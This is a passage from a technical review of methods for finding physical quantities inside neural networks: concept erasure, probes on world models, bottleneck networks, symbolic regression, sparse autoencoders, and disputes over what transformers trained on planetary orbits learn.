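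LEACE has to bring this difference to zero, which it can do only by removing the distinction between long and short, even though the layer held no information about the simulator beyond what length implies. He et al. prove more generally that when two labels are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for one cannot hide the other both overall and within each group of the first. A physics score that drops after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the probe relied on identity.

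Their remedy is to erase the label's traces only within groups. For the pendulums, this means equalising the layer's averages for P and Q separately among long pendulums and among short ones. The layer in the example would lose nothing, because its averages already match within each group. A layer that encoded only the simulator would lose everything, including its spurious reading of length, so this version of the test separates the two cases. They also tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. Erasing within groups recovered most of the accuracy that a linear probe for the diagnosis had lost under ordinary LEACE.

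*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a different eraser, which hides the label from linear probes while preserving a chosen target. This may be useful in engineering, but it can't be used to test whether the target survives erasure, because it is designed to preserve the target.

A simpler option for researchers who run their own simulations is to give P and Q the same mix of lengths. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used naturally paired data, summaries of Swiss court cases in two languages. Erasing the language from the summaries' representations made matching summaries easier to find in every comparison except one, where the search was already perfect.

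Erasing a concept may also remove other information. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) warns that this can happen when a linear projection is used to remove a concept that is encoded non-linearly. One control is to erase a random part of the representation that carries as much of its variation as the part erased for the concept. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation from a late layer of the language model BERT brought paired sentences that differ in negation 9.9% closer together, while the matched random erasure changed the distance by 0.1%.

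### A test on three latent world models

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (October 2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied several of these controls to current systems. A latent world model has an encoder, which turns observations into a representation, and a second part that predicts the next representation from the current one and an action. They tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from task rewards, and LeWM, which learns only to predict its own representations. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained four copies of each model for each task, both on the exact physical state and on images.

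Their main probes were separate networks for each position, angle or velocity, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They collected 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions and split them by whole episode, 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a control probe, which they trained on the true state with shuffled targets. The control shows how large the error would be from guessing, but it doesn't measure how easily a probe could memorise from a model's representation, because it isn't trained on one.

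Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions, and velocity errors between 3% and 22%. The velocity errors on CartPole, again as percentages of the control's error, show where the difficulty lay:

| Input to the model | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 2.28 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Images (three frames for TD-MPC2 and LeWM) | 9.51 | 11.45 | 10.16 |
| The same images plus true velocity | 8.06 | 1.90 | 1.29 |
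| One image | – | 130.61 | 130.39 |
| One image plus true velocity | – | 1.81 | 1.28 |

The probes failed to recover velocity from a single still image, which contains none. This is good evidence that the low errors elsewhere were not an artefact of the probes, but it doesn't settle what the encoders computed. The models in the top row received velocity as an input, so their scores show only that they preserved it. For LeWM on images, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the probe three successive representations at once, so the probe could have estimated velocity itself by comparing three positions. They report no probes on raw images or untrained encoders, which would help to show whether the trained encoder or the probe computed velocity. All the held-out episodes used the same cart and pole, so the experiment did not test other masses or lengths.

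They also measured how well the model predicts its own future representations, which probes miss. Starting from one representation, the model uses the recorded actions to predict the next H representations, each from the one before. Latent rollout consistency is the R² between the predicted representation and the one the encoder produces from the actual observations. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single image plus the true velocity, earned a reward of 865 on CartPole, close to the 878 TD-MPC2 earned with the exact state. Its velocity error was only 1.81%, but its consistency after 30 steps was 5.0%, so its predictions that far ahead were almost worthless.

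Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This fits the results on images better than those on exact states. Given the exact state, LeWM had a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps and a reward of 757, above their success threshold of 700. On images, positions can be recovered reliably, but the evidence for velocities is less clear. Recovering either quantity does not guarantee that the model can predict how it will change.

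### How simple should a probe be?

Simple probes are useful because they can learn less of the task themselves. *The Observer Effect in World Models* illustrates the risk of training more than a simple probe, using several networks that had predicted simulated supernovae poorly. Linear probes on their frozen layers reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true energy. Fine-tuning a whole network on the same task raised the correlation to 0.71. Most of the ability to predict energy must have come from the fine-tuning, since the correlation was so low when the layers were frozen.

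A linear probe may fail because of how a layer encodes a quantity, even when the layer contains that quantity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the exact state of a simulated cart and pole with an invertible non-linear function, so no information was lost and a planner working in the scrambled coordinates could still use all of it. A linear probe recovered the state poorly, but a small neural network recovered it with an R² of 1. *The Observer Effect in World Models* also accepts that linear probes may miss quantities with a more complex encoding.

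Sometimes changing what a probe predicts solves the problem without a more powerful probe. As a pendulum passes over the top, its angle jumps from 180° to −180°, and a linear probe cannot reproduce that jump from a smooth representation. So Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained their probes to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump, and calculated the angle from those.

When only the more powerful probe succeeds, its advantage still needs checking. In one of Hewitt and Liang's tests, probes predicted which other word in a sentence each word depends on. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and a small neural network scored 92.3%. The small network also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its extra 3.3 points could easily have come from memorisation. Barez and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest probe and being cautious about a result that appears only with a more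 complex one. For a physical quantity, that means also trying the complex probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network being studied, and testing it on whole simulations left out of its training data.

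## Finding quantities that were not named in advance

A probe needs labels, so it can find only quantities that a researcher has already thought of. If a pendulum network encoded a useful quantity that no textbook names, probes for length, angle and energy would miss it. Researchers have looked for such quantities by forcing a network to pass its information through a very narrow layer, by searching for formulas that reproduce a layer's activations, and by rewriting a layer as a sum of simpler features. These methods need fewer labels than a probe, but someone still has to identify the quantities they find.

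### Narrow bottlenecks

SciNet is a neural network whose encoder compresses observations into a few numbers. Its decoder receives those numbers and a question, which it must answer without access to the observations. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger et al., 2020) gives the example of a particle moving at constant speed. The observations are its first few positions, and the question is where it will be at a later time t′. The answer is x₀ + vt′, so the encoder needs to pass on only the starting position x₀ and the speed v. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which has to reproduce its whole input, SciNet can drop anything that no question depends on.

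Iten and colleagues also wanted each quantity in its own unit. They used a type of network, the disentangling variational autoencoder, that adds random noise to each unit of the bottleneck. In its standard form, training minimises

prediction error + β · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

where Dᵢ measures how far the noisy value of unit i, for a given input, departs from a standard bell curve that is the same for every input. A unit that carries no information costs nothing, so training tends to switch off units that the answers don't need. The penalty also favours units that vary independently of one another.

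After SciNet had trained on damped pendulums, one unit held the frequency, another held the damping factor, and the spare units stayed at zero. Nobody had labelled either of these case parameters. In a simulated quantum experiment, the error fell sharply once the bottleneck had two units for one quantum bit and six for a pair, matching the number of parameters that quantum theory requires. Comparing the error at different bottleneck sizes can therefore show how many quantities matter before anyone knows what they are.

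For SciNet's best-known result, Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, assuming circular orbits. SciNet had to predict these directions for later weeks from two units, each of which could change only by the same amount every week. The direction of Mars from Earth doesn't change this steadily, because Mars sometimes reverses its drift against the stars. Measured from the Sun, however, Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°. After training, the two units held linear combinations of these Sun-centred angles.

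The researchers imposed the rule that only a constant may be added, and that rule accounts for much of the result. The data also already contained half of the answer, Earth's Sun-centred angle, because the Sun's direction from Earth is exactly opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun. The network did have to compute the Sun-centred angle of Mars, but both angles are state variables rather than laws.

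Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, narrowed the bottleneck to a single unit. A Siamese network applies the same function f to two observations, x and x′, and computes

F = sigmoid(w · (f(x) − f(x′))² + b)

The sigmoid function turns the result into the probability that the observations come from different trajectories. For this probability to be accurate, f has to stay the same along each trajectory and differ between trajectories, as a conserved quantity does.

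Wetzel and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 pairs of observations of bodies orbiting a fixed mass, plus mismatched pairs. It classified about 97% of test pairs correctly. They then fitted polynomials in position and velocity to f. A linear formula had an R² of about 0, and a quadratic one reached 0.994, with nearly all its weight on two terms:

f ≈ −403 · (x·v_y − y·v_x)

The expression in brackets is the angular momentum of a body of unit mass. Energy is also conserved in these orbits, but the single unit tracked energy only when Wetzel and colleagues trained the network on trajectories that all had the same angular momentum. A quantity can therefore matter to the system even if a narrow bottleneck doesn't encode it.

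They ran a similar check in special relativity, where the network had to recognise one event as measured by two observers. It learned the spacetime interval, −t² + x² + y² + z². When every event had the same interval, test accuracy fell from 92% to 57%, barely better than guessing. This suggests there was no other invariant to find, although they caution that a network too weak to find one would produce the same result.

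### What gets through a bottleneck

A bottleneck keeps out memorised examples only if it is too narrow for them. A noisy unit can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

where S is the variance of the signal and N that of the noise. If the signal's spread is 100 times the noise's, S/N is 10,000 and the limit is 6.6 bits, which is also what it takes to tell 100 pendulums apart. A network trained on 100 pendulums could in principle use that unit as a serial number and store each pendulum's properties in the decoder's weights. With 50,000 pendulums, a serial number takes 15.6 bits and no longer fits.

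If all the training data share a quirk, such as a single value of g, the decoder can store it in its weights, so the bottleneck doesn't have to encode it.

A narrow layer also keeps whatever helps with the task, whether or not it is physics. If each orbit in the Siamese experiment had been filmed against a different background, f could have encoded the background instead of the angular momentum, because both would stay constant along a trajectory.

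The penalty for dependent units causes a different problem when physical quantities are correlated in the training data. If the longer pendulums were also more heavily damped, the penalty would favour a mixture of frequency and damping over the two separate quantities. Iten and colleagues recovered textbook quantities from data in which those quantities varied independently, and left correlated data for future work. No general remedy exists. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) explain in *From Observation to Insight* that infinitely many representations fit the same observations equally well, so an inductive bias has to select one.

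### From activations to formulas

The polynomials fitted to the Siamese network are a simple way of turning activations into a formula. Symbolic regression searches more widely. The program starts with building blocks such as +, ×, √ and constants, and combines them into candidate formulas. Many programs imitate evolution by repeatedly keeping the best candidates and altering or recombining them at random. They judge candidates by a score such as

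error + c · length

where c sets the penalty for long formulas. For pendulums between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the formula 0.93 + 1.04L gives the period to within about 0.04 seconds. The formula 2.006√L is more accurate and also shorter, so it wins. A long enough polynomial could match its accuracy over this range, and only the penalty on length would rule that out. The search also needs suitable ingredients. It can't find √L without a square root or an equivalent operation, and it can't find L at all if its inputs are the pixels of a film.

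A large network has too many inputs for such a search. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues addressed this problem with graph networks, which break the calculation into small steps. To predict how a group of particles will move, a graph network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, adds up the messages each particle receives, and derives the particle's acceleration from the total. They penalised large messages, so that few message components stayed active. In simulations with known forces, these components were close to linear combinations of the true forces, and symbolic regression could often recover the force law from them. Lemos and colleagues later applied the approach to 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and inferred the bodies' masses.

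Much of the physics was built in before training began. The graph network computes forces between pairs of bodies, applies one rule to every pair and adds up the effects. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second and third laws, and required the force law to be the same everywhere and in every orientation. The network then had to learn the masses, and how the force depends on mass and distance, from the data. The result shows only that a network with a component reserved for a force can learn the right one. Vafa and colleagues later extracted formulas from orbit networks without such a component, and those formulas did not match Newton's law.

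Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, built in much less. Their networks predicted properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N. The most important property was the binding energy, which physicists have approximated since 1935 with the formula

E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

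where A is N + Z. The terms represent the nucleus's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the imbalance between protons and neutrons, and a pairing effect that depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

The networks received each value of Z and N as an arbitrary symbol with its own learned list of numbers, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. In networks that predicted unseen nuclei well, the lists still lay in numerical order along a helix, with even numbers separated from odd ones. All the networks fitted their training nuclei closely, and their training errors were unrelated to this ordering, but their errors on unseen nuclei were smaller when the ordering was stronger. The ordering therefore distinguished networks that generalised from those that had only memorised. However, the networks were trained on different shares of the data, from 10% to 90%,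 so the amount of training data may explain both the ordering and the accuracy.

Kitouni and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer along the directions in which its activations vary most. The activations along one direction resembled the volume term, and those along another resembled the pairing term. Along a third, they formed a staircase pattern that is missing from the 1935 formula but predicted by the more advanced nuclear shell model. The researchers also ran symbolic regression on the layer's features. The resulting formula predicted binding energies better than both the 1935 formula and formulas found by searching the data directly, though it was harder to interpret.

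Kitouni and colleagues claim "hints" of the shell model in the paper's main text, but in the impact statement they say that the network learned it. The evidence described here supports the weaker claim, because they selected the matches by comparing many directions with many physical terms and keeping the most similar.

### Sparse autoencoders

Posner and colleagues observe that symbolic regression has succeeded mostly on isolated systems whose equations were already known. For large scientific models, a growing number of studies instead use sparse autoencoders, which can be attached to a trained network and do not need a formula.

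The idea is that a layer of 64 units may encode far more than 64 quantities, as long as only a few matter for any one input. Each quantity gets a direction in the layer, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. From the activations h it computes a much longer list of feature values, z, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m + b_d

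Each d is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. In the traditional version, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first part favors an accurate copy, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. If the length of each d were not fixed, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and stretching every d, without making more values zero. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values.

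None of this requires labels, but researchers still have to work out what the features mean. The method comes from work on language and images, but *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) points out that features for physical systems have to capture continuous motion rather than separate concepts.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (*Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to one layer of Walrus, a foundation model for fluids and other continuous media. Other researchers have steered Walrus by editing its activations. The autoencoder produced more than 20,000 features, too many to inspect one by one, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling, to decide which to examine first. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other.

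Some features played similar roles at different simulation settings, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond cleanly to the components physicists usually divide such flows into. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also found that Walrus made some structures too diffuse and others too concentrated, and they traced part of this to changes in which features were active. They leave open how much of the messiness of these results comes from Walrus and how much from studying a single layer with a single tool. Ranking features by enstrophy also shares some of the problem with probes, because it would probably leave features unrelated to swirling unexamined.

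### Matches found by chance

When thousands of features are compared with a list of known concepts, some feature will match some concept by luck. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) accounts for this risk in a study of physics-informed networks, which take a position x and a time t and output the value of a physical field there. Training penalises violations of a known equation, so the law comes from the researcher rather than from data. Patil and colleagues trained 18 networks on six equations and used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the 128 activations of each network's last hidden layer as 512 features. For each quantity on a list, such as the field's gradient, they picked the feature that correlated most strongly with it over 4,000 held-out points.

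To account for the number of features searched, they then shuffled the quantity's values among the points 500 times and recorded the best of the 512 correlations each time. With 4,000 independent points, the best of 512 unrelated features would exceed a correlation of 0.065 about once in 50 shuffles. The correlations for the real matches, averaged over three networks per equation, ranged from 0.675 to 0.943.

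However, shuffling also destroys smoothness. Both the physical field and the features change gradually from point to point, so neighbouring points are not independent evidence. If the 4,000 points provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the best of 512 unrelated features would typically reach about 0.65. Features from an untrained network would make a fairer comparison because they are also smooth, but Patil and colleagues do not report that comparison.

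They also compared each chosen feature with ten others of similar average activity. They removed each feature from the layer and measured the share of the domain that contained 80% of the resulting change in output. The last column below shows the chosen feature's share minus the average share for the other ten:

| Equation | Network's error | Best correlation | Difference from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
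| Heat | 2.5% | 0.845 | −0.025 |
| Schrödinger | 11.9% | 0.881 | −0.013 |
| Burgers | 20.7% | 0.785 | +0.005 |
| Convection, speed 1 | 26.6% | 0.841 | +0.049 |
| Allen–Cahn | 93.0% | 0.675 | +0.043 |
| Convection, speed 30 | 95.1% | 0.943 | +0.125 |

The paper defines a negative difference as the expected result, because it means the chosen feature has a more concentrated effect. Four of the six differences are positive, so by this definition the control mostly failed, yet the discussion of the results treats positive values as successes.

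The strongest match comes from the least accurate network. Its equation describes a wave moving at speed 30, so the true solution depends only on x − 30t. Patil and colleagues conclude that the network learned this fundamental quantity even though it could not solve the equation. A simpler explanation is that the matching feature just tracks time, which the network receives as an input. Such a feature would score just as well if x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, because x − 30t then has a correlation of −0.998 with t, and the sign doesn't matter for choosing a match.

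Removing features adds little evidence about their meaning in this setting. The last hidden layer feeds the output linearly, so removing feature k changes the output at each point by

Δu(x, t) = z_k(x, t) · constant

The change therefore occurs exactly where the feature is active, whatever the feature represents. The features also did not replicate well. When Patil and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from a different random start and paired the most similar directions, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, where 1 means identical. Random directions in 128 dimensions would reach up to about 0.27.

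### A stricter test on a neutrino model

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT. This model analyses data from IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light caused by neutrinos. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 activations, and a separate output stage, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the 256 activations as 1,024 features, with 16 active on average.

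They divided a million simulated events into separate groups for training the autoencoder, checking its accuracy, finding candidate features, confirming them and running interventions. They chose the autoencoder's settings without using any physical labels. A candidate then had to pass several tests:

- It had to separate two classes of events, such as clean and noisy ones, in the group used to find candidates, and they measured it again on the confirmation group.
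- It had to keep separating them after the researchers matched the events on nuisance variables, namely the number of pulses, the total light, the number of fully recorded pulses and the neutrino's true direction.
- To count as used, it had to change a head's output by more than comparable features did when they removed or overwrote it.

They also trained three more autoencoders from different random starts to see whether the same kinds of feature returned.

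Very few features passed the first two tests. The strongest was active for bright events made up mostly of fully recorded pulses. Given one event from each class, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time before matching and 79% after, compared with 50% for guessing. A feature with a similar role appeared in all four autoencoders and passed every matching test in three of them. A feature for noisy events did so in only one. Matching eliminated many apparent discoveries. For example, 207 features rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, but none qualified as a feature for direction after matching.

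This answers the objection about chance much better than a single correlation could. The surviving features also responded as expected to altered inputs. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues added artificial noisy pulses to events, the noise feature rose and the bright-clean feature fell. But these features mostly describe measurement quality, so they are closer to case parameters than to laws of neutrino physics.

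The direction head barely used them. Removing the bright-clean feature changed the average error in direction by 0.03°, about as much as removing an unrelated feature. Replacing the whole representation with its average moved the predicted direction by 56°. The head's output depended strongly on one broad feature linked to brightness, but that feature had failed the matching tests. Of all the directions in the layer, the one the head was most sensitive to matched no named quantity.

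Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same frozen representation to predict the error in the direction estimate. Removing the bright-clean feature raised this head's predicted error by a factor of about 1.36, which fits the idea that dim, noisy events are harder to reconstruct. Whether a quantity counts as used therefore depends on which output is tested as well as on the layer.

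The autoencoder also missed information that the layer contained. Linear probes predicted several measures of an event's shape with R² values between 0.46 and 0.65, but no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for shape. A feature for depth in the detector was clear in the second layer and absent from the last. A list of features from one layer can therefore omit quantities that the network represents.

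### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues object more broadly that these methods interpret the model, not the world. They cite models of single cells whose internal patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which, so even a perfect reading of such a model would give a biologist the wrong mechanism. They conclude that explanatory structure has to be encouraged during training and can't simply be extracted afterward.

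Studying the model is the right way to learn what a layer encodes. The objection applies when someone presents a feature as a discovery about nature, which needs a test that doesn't involve the network. For example, anyone can check that x·v_y − y·v_x stays constant along a real orbit. The formula that Kitouni and colleagues extracted can be tested on newly measured nuclei. Its success on existing nuclei suggests that a network trained without imposed physical structure can sometimes yield something useful after training. SciNet and the graph networks fit Posner and colleagues' conclusion better, because their success depended on structure that researchers imposed before training.

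PolarBERT's features have not yet passed a test of this kind, because all the events in the study came from a simulation. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues designed their procedure so that it can also run on real detector data, where the true directions are unknown. Until someone runs it on real data, a feature that passes every control could still reflect how the simulator models the ice and the electronics.

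## Three readings of networks trained on planetary orbits

Three research groups disagree about what networks learn when trained to predict simulated planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues retrained their network on new tasks and found no sign of Newtonian mechanics. *The Observer Effect in World Models* attributes this result to the retraining and reports that a linear probe can read gravitational force from the frozen network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, conclude that a network can learn either Newton's forces or Kepler's ellipses, depending on how many past positions it receives.

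Orbits are a useful test case because two different rules predict them equally well. Kepler's rule is geometric: a planet moves along an ellipse with its star at one focus. Newton's rule is that the star pulls on the planet with a force

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This force changes the planet's velocity from moment to moment.

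### The network and its predictions

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. They recorded the x and y coordinates of every body once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the other half. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between the Earth and the Sun), and they divided this range into 7,000 bins. Their network, a transformer with 109 million weights, takes a sequence of bin numbers, called tokens, and predicts the next ones, as a language model does with words. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

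The network had clearly learned something about orbits. On solar systems outside the training set, its R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here, because planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score about 0.998 against the spread of each orbit. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

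### The inductive bias probe

To find out what, Vafa and colleagues gave the network new tasks with very little data and examined how it filled in the rest. Their method, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for, and define its state. For Newtonian mechanics they used six numbers, which cover the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
2. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on that state. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each using a different weighted sum of the six numbers.
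3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, and collect every copy's predictions for the same held-out inputs.
4. Compare these predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets.

The comparison uses pairs of inputs. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the score is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

where m_D is the copy that they fine-tuned on dataset D, and the average runs over all the datasets. Suppose two planets in different solar systems have almost the same masses, distance and velocity. Any smooth function of the state then gives them almost the same output, so a network that extrapolates from the state should give them similar predictions after every round of fine-tuning. Planets in very different states should usually get different predictions. If the network extrapolated just as the oracle does, a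 plot of its scores against the oracle's would follow a 45-degree line. The orbit network's scores did not. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The oracle has one advantage unrelated to inductive bias. It receives the planet's mass, while the network receives only positions, from which the mass is hard to infer because it barely affects the planet's orbit. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this problem in a second experiment, with a network trained on 10 million pairs of bodies whose masses were much closer together. Both bodies in a pair circle their common centre. The heavier one traces the smaller orbit, and the period depends on the total mass, so their positions reveal the masses. Each fine-tuned copy was also given two labelled points from every sequence it had to complete. The results were still poor, so missing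 information is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

Vafa and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks only on simpler systems, including the board game Othello. One of their Othello scores is high if different sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same prediction. The other is high if different boards get different predictions. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and 0.624, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, training on games had given the network no bias towards the board. But it had taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect. When both networks were fine-tuned to tell which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

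Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to give similar predictions for different game boards that allow the same next moves. They suggest that the networks may keep only the part of the state that matters for the next token. A network trained on orbits could likewise keep only what it needs to predict the next position, which need not include the force if the orbit is a perfect ellipse.

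### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested for force directly. They fine-tuned the orbit network on the true force vectors at 1% of the observations of our solar system's eight planets, then compared its predictions for the remaining observations with the true forces. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. Most of these planets have nearly circular orbits, so the correct prediction is usually close to a vector of length 1 pointing at the Sun. The network's predictions were poor, but it had at most ten labels per planet, which is very little data for adjusting 109 million weights.

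In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched its predictions, and repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies. The correct answer is that F is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The five searches returned:

- (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)
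- cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))
- cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. They fine-tuned one network and drew five samples of 1,000 points from its predictions, so the fitted formula changed between samples but the network didn't. A search for short formulas can easily return a different one for each sample if the predictions don't follow any short formula. The second formula is hardly a law, because its value varies by less than one part in 100,000 if m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which never exceeds 0.001 in these simulations.

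The strongest force can also be about two billion times the weakest, because planet masses vary by a factor of 10,000, star masses by a factor of 10 and squared distances by a factor of about 20,000. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, most of which would come from a few heavy planets close to their stars.

The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the procedure can work. But the oracle was a lookup table that found the two training states most similar to each new state and combined their forces, much as network B does with pendulums. Vafa and colleagues also chose test states that closely resembled the training states. A predictor can therefore pass this test without encoding any law, as long as it compares planets by mass and distance. The orbit network's failure is evidence that, after fine-tuning, it did not compare them that way.

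### Reading force from a frozen layer

*The Observer Effect in World Models* uses a non-invasive physical probe (PhyIP) instead of fine-tuning. A linear probe predicts a quantity's value at the next time step from a frozen layer, using the same weights at every time step. The researchers fit the probe on data from the network's training range, test it outside that range, and use symbolic regression to turn its predictions into a formula.

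The paper justifies the linear probe with a bound on its error. Let h be the layer's activations, W the probe's weights and Δs the change in the physical quantity over one time step. Then

average of |W·h − Δs|² ≤ C₁·ε + C₂·K²·Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the system's states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last term shrinks quickly as the time step Δt gets shorter. K measures curvature, or how fast the quantity's slope can change from one state to another. A linear probe has one fixed slope, so it does worse when the true slope varies more.

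The derivation assumes that the quantity changes smoothly and that the network predicts the next state by adding a correction g(h) to the current one, with g(0) = 0. It then replaces g with its linear part, on the grounds that an accurate network must have an accurate linear part, but this doesn't follow. If g(h) = h³, for example, the network can be perfectly accurate when h is the cube root of the true change, yet the linear part of g at zero is zero. The bound therefore also needs the assumption that the step from the layer to the prediction is nearly linear. A network of Vafa and colleagues' design doesn't clearly meet the original assumptions, since it chooses the next position from a list of bins instead of adding a correction.

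The bound is also very loose for gravity. The slope of 1/r² changes at a rate of 6/r⁴, which is 100 million times greater at 0.3 AU than at 30 AU. K has to be large enough for the worst case, so even a perfect predictor could have a large probe error.

The bound also doesn't depend on how the network makes its predictions, so if it holds, it holds for any accurate predictor, including one that continues ellipses. The theory therefore predicts that a probe will succeed whether the network uses Kepler's rule or Newton's.

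The paper tested PhyIP on a 109-million-weight transformer in a replication of the orbit experiment. The table shows how well several methods predicted the force vector on 50 test sets outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| PhyIP | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe with separate weights for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
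| Small neural network on the frozen layer | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The researchers chose the layer for PhyIP by its performance on these same 50 test sets, which makes PhyIP's score somewhat too favourable, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 is still large.

They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning changed the weights by about 10%. Among the units whose weights changed most, the strongest correlation with a planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass held steady. The paper argues that the fine-tuning data encouraged shortcuts because every star in it has exactly the Sun's mass. This could explain the result of the solar-system test but not the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues used star masses between 0.5 and 5 in the formula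 experiment. A drop of 0.15 in single units is also too small to support the paper's claim that the network lost all information about distance.

The methods behind the 0.91 and 0.05 results differ in more than whether the network was fine-tuned. The paper describes training the frozen probe on 10,000 varied trajectories but fine-tuning the network on the narrow solar-system data. It also lists a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues selected for their solar-system test. A higher learning rate generally moves the weights further. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require the same labelled data for both methods and a properly chosen learning rate for the fine-tuned network.

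On the real solar system, PhyIP did well for most planets, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus and its average error for Uranus was about 70%. Vafa and colleagues had chosen their simulated orbits so that our solar system would lie within the training range, so extrapolation is unlikely to explain these failures. The fine-tuned network did much worse. Its correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9, which means it predicted a repulsive force instead of an attractive one.

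PhyIP's formula is also further from Newton's law than the paper suggests. From seven candidates, the researchers selected

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

where the sine contains what they call residual noise. Newton's law has no second term, and the 1/r² term here includes neither mass. At 10 AU this term is only 0.001, while a sine can be as large as 1, so the "noise" could supply most of the predicted force. A simpler candidate from the same search was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which grows with distance. The search found a formula that contains an inverse square, which is much weaker evidence than recovering the law.

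### When fine-tuning hides a failure

The paper's experiments on fluids make a stronger case against fine-tuning. In the supernova test described earlier, the average error in the energy readings fell from 140% with a linear probe to 18% after full fine-tuning. The energy depends on quantities such as density and temperature, which the network receives as inputs, so the network could learn the relation during fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the 18% figure might conclude that the original network had already encoded the physics of the explosion.

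Fine-tuning can therefore make a network look either better or worse than it was. Sometimes it makes little difference. In the simulated turbulent gas, the fully fine-tuned network reached a correlation of 0.81 with the true energy, close to the frozen probe's 0.83.

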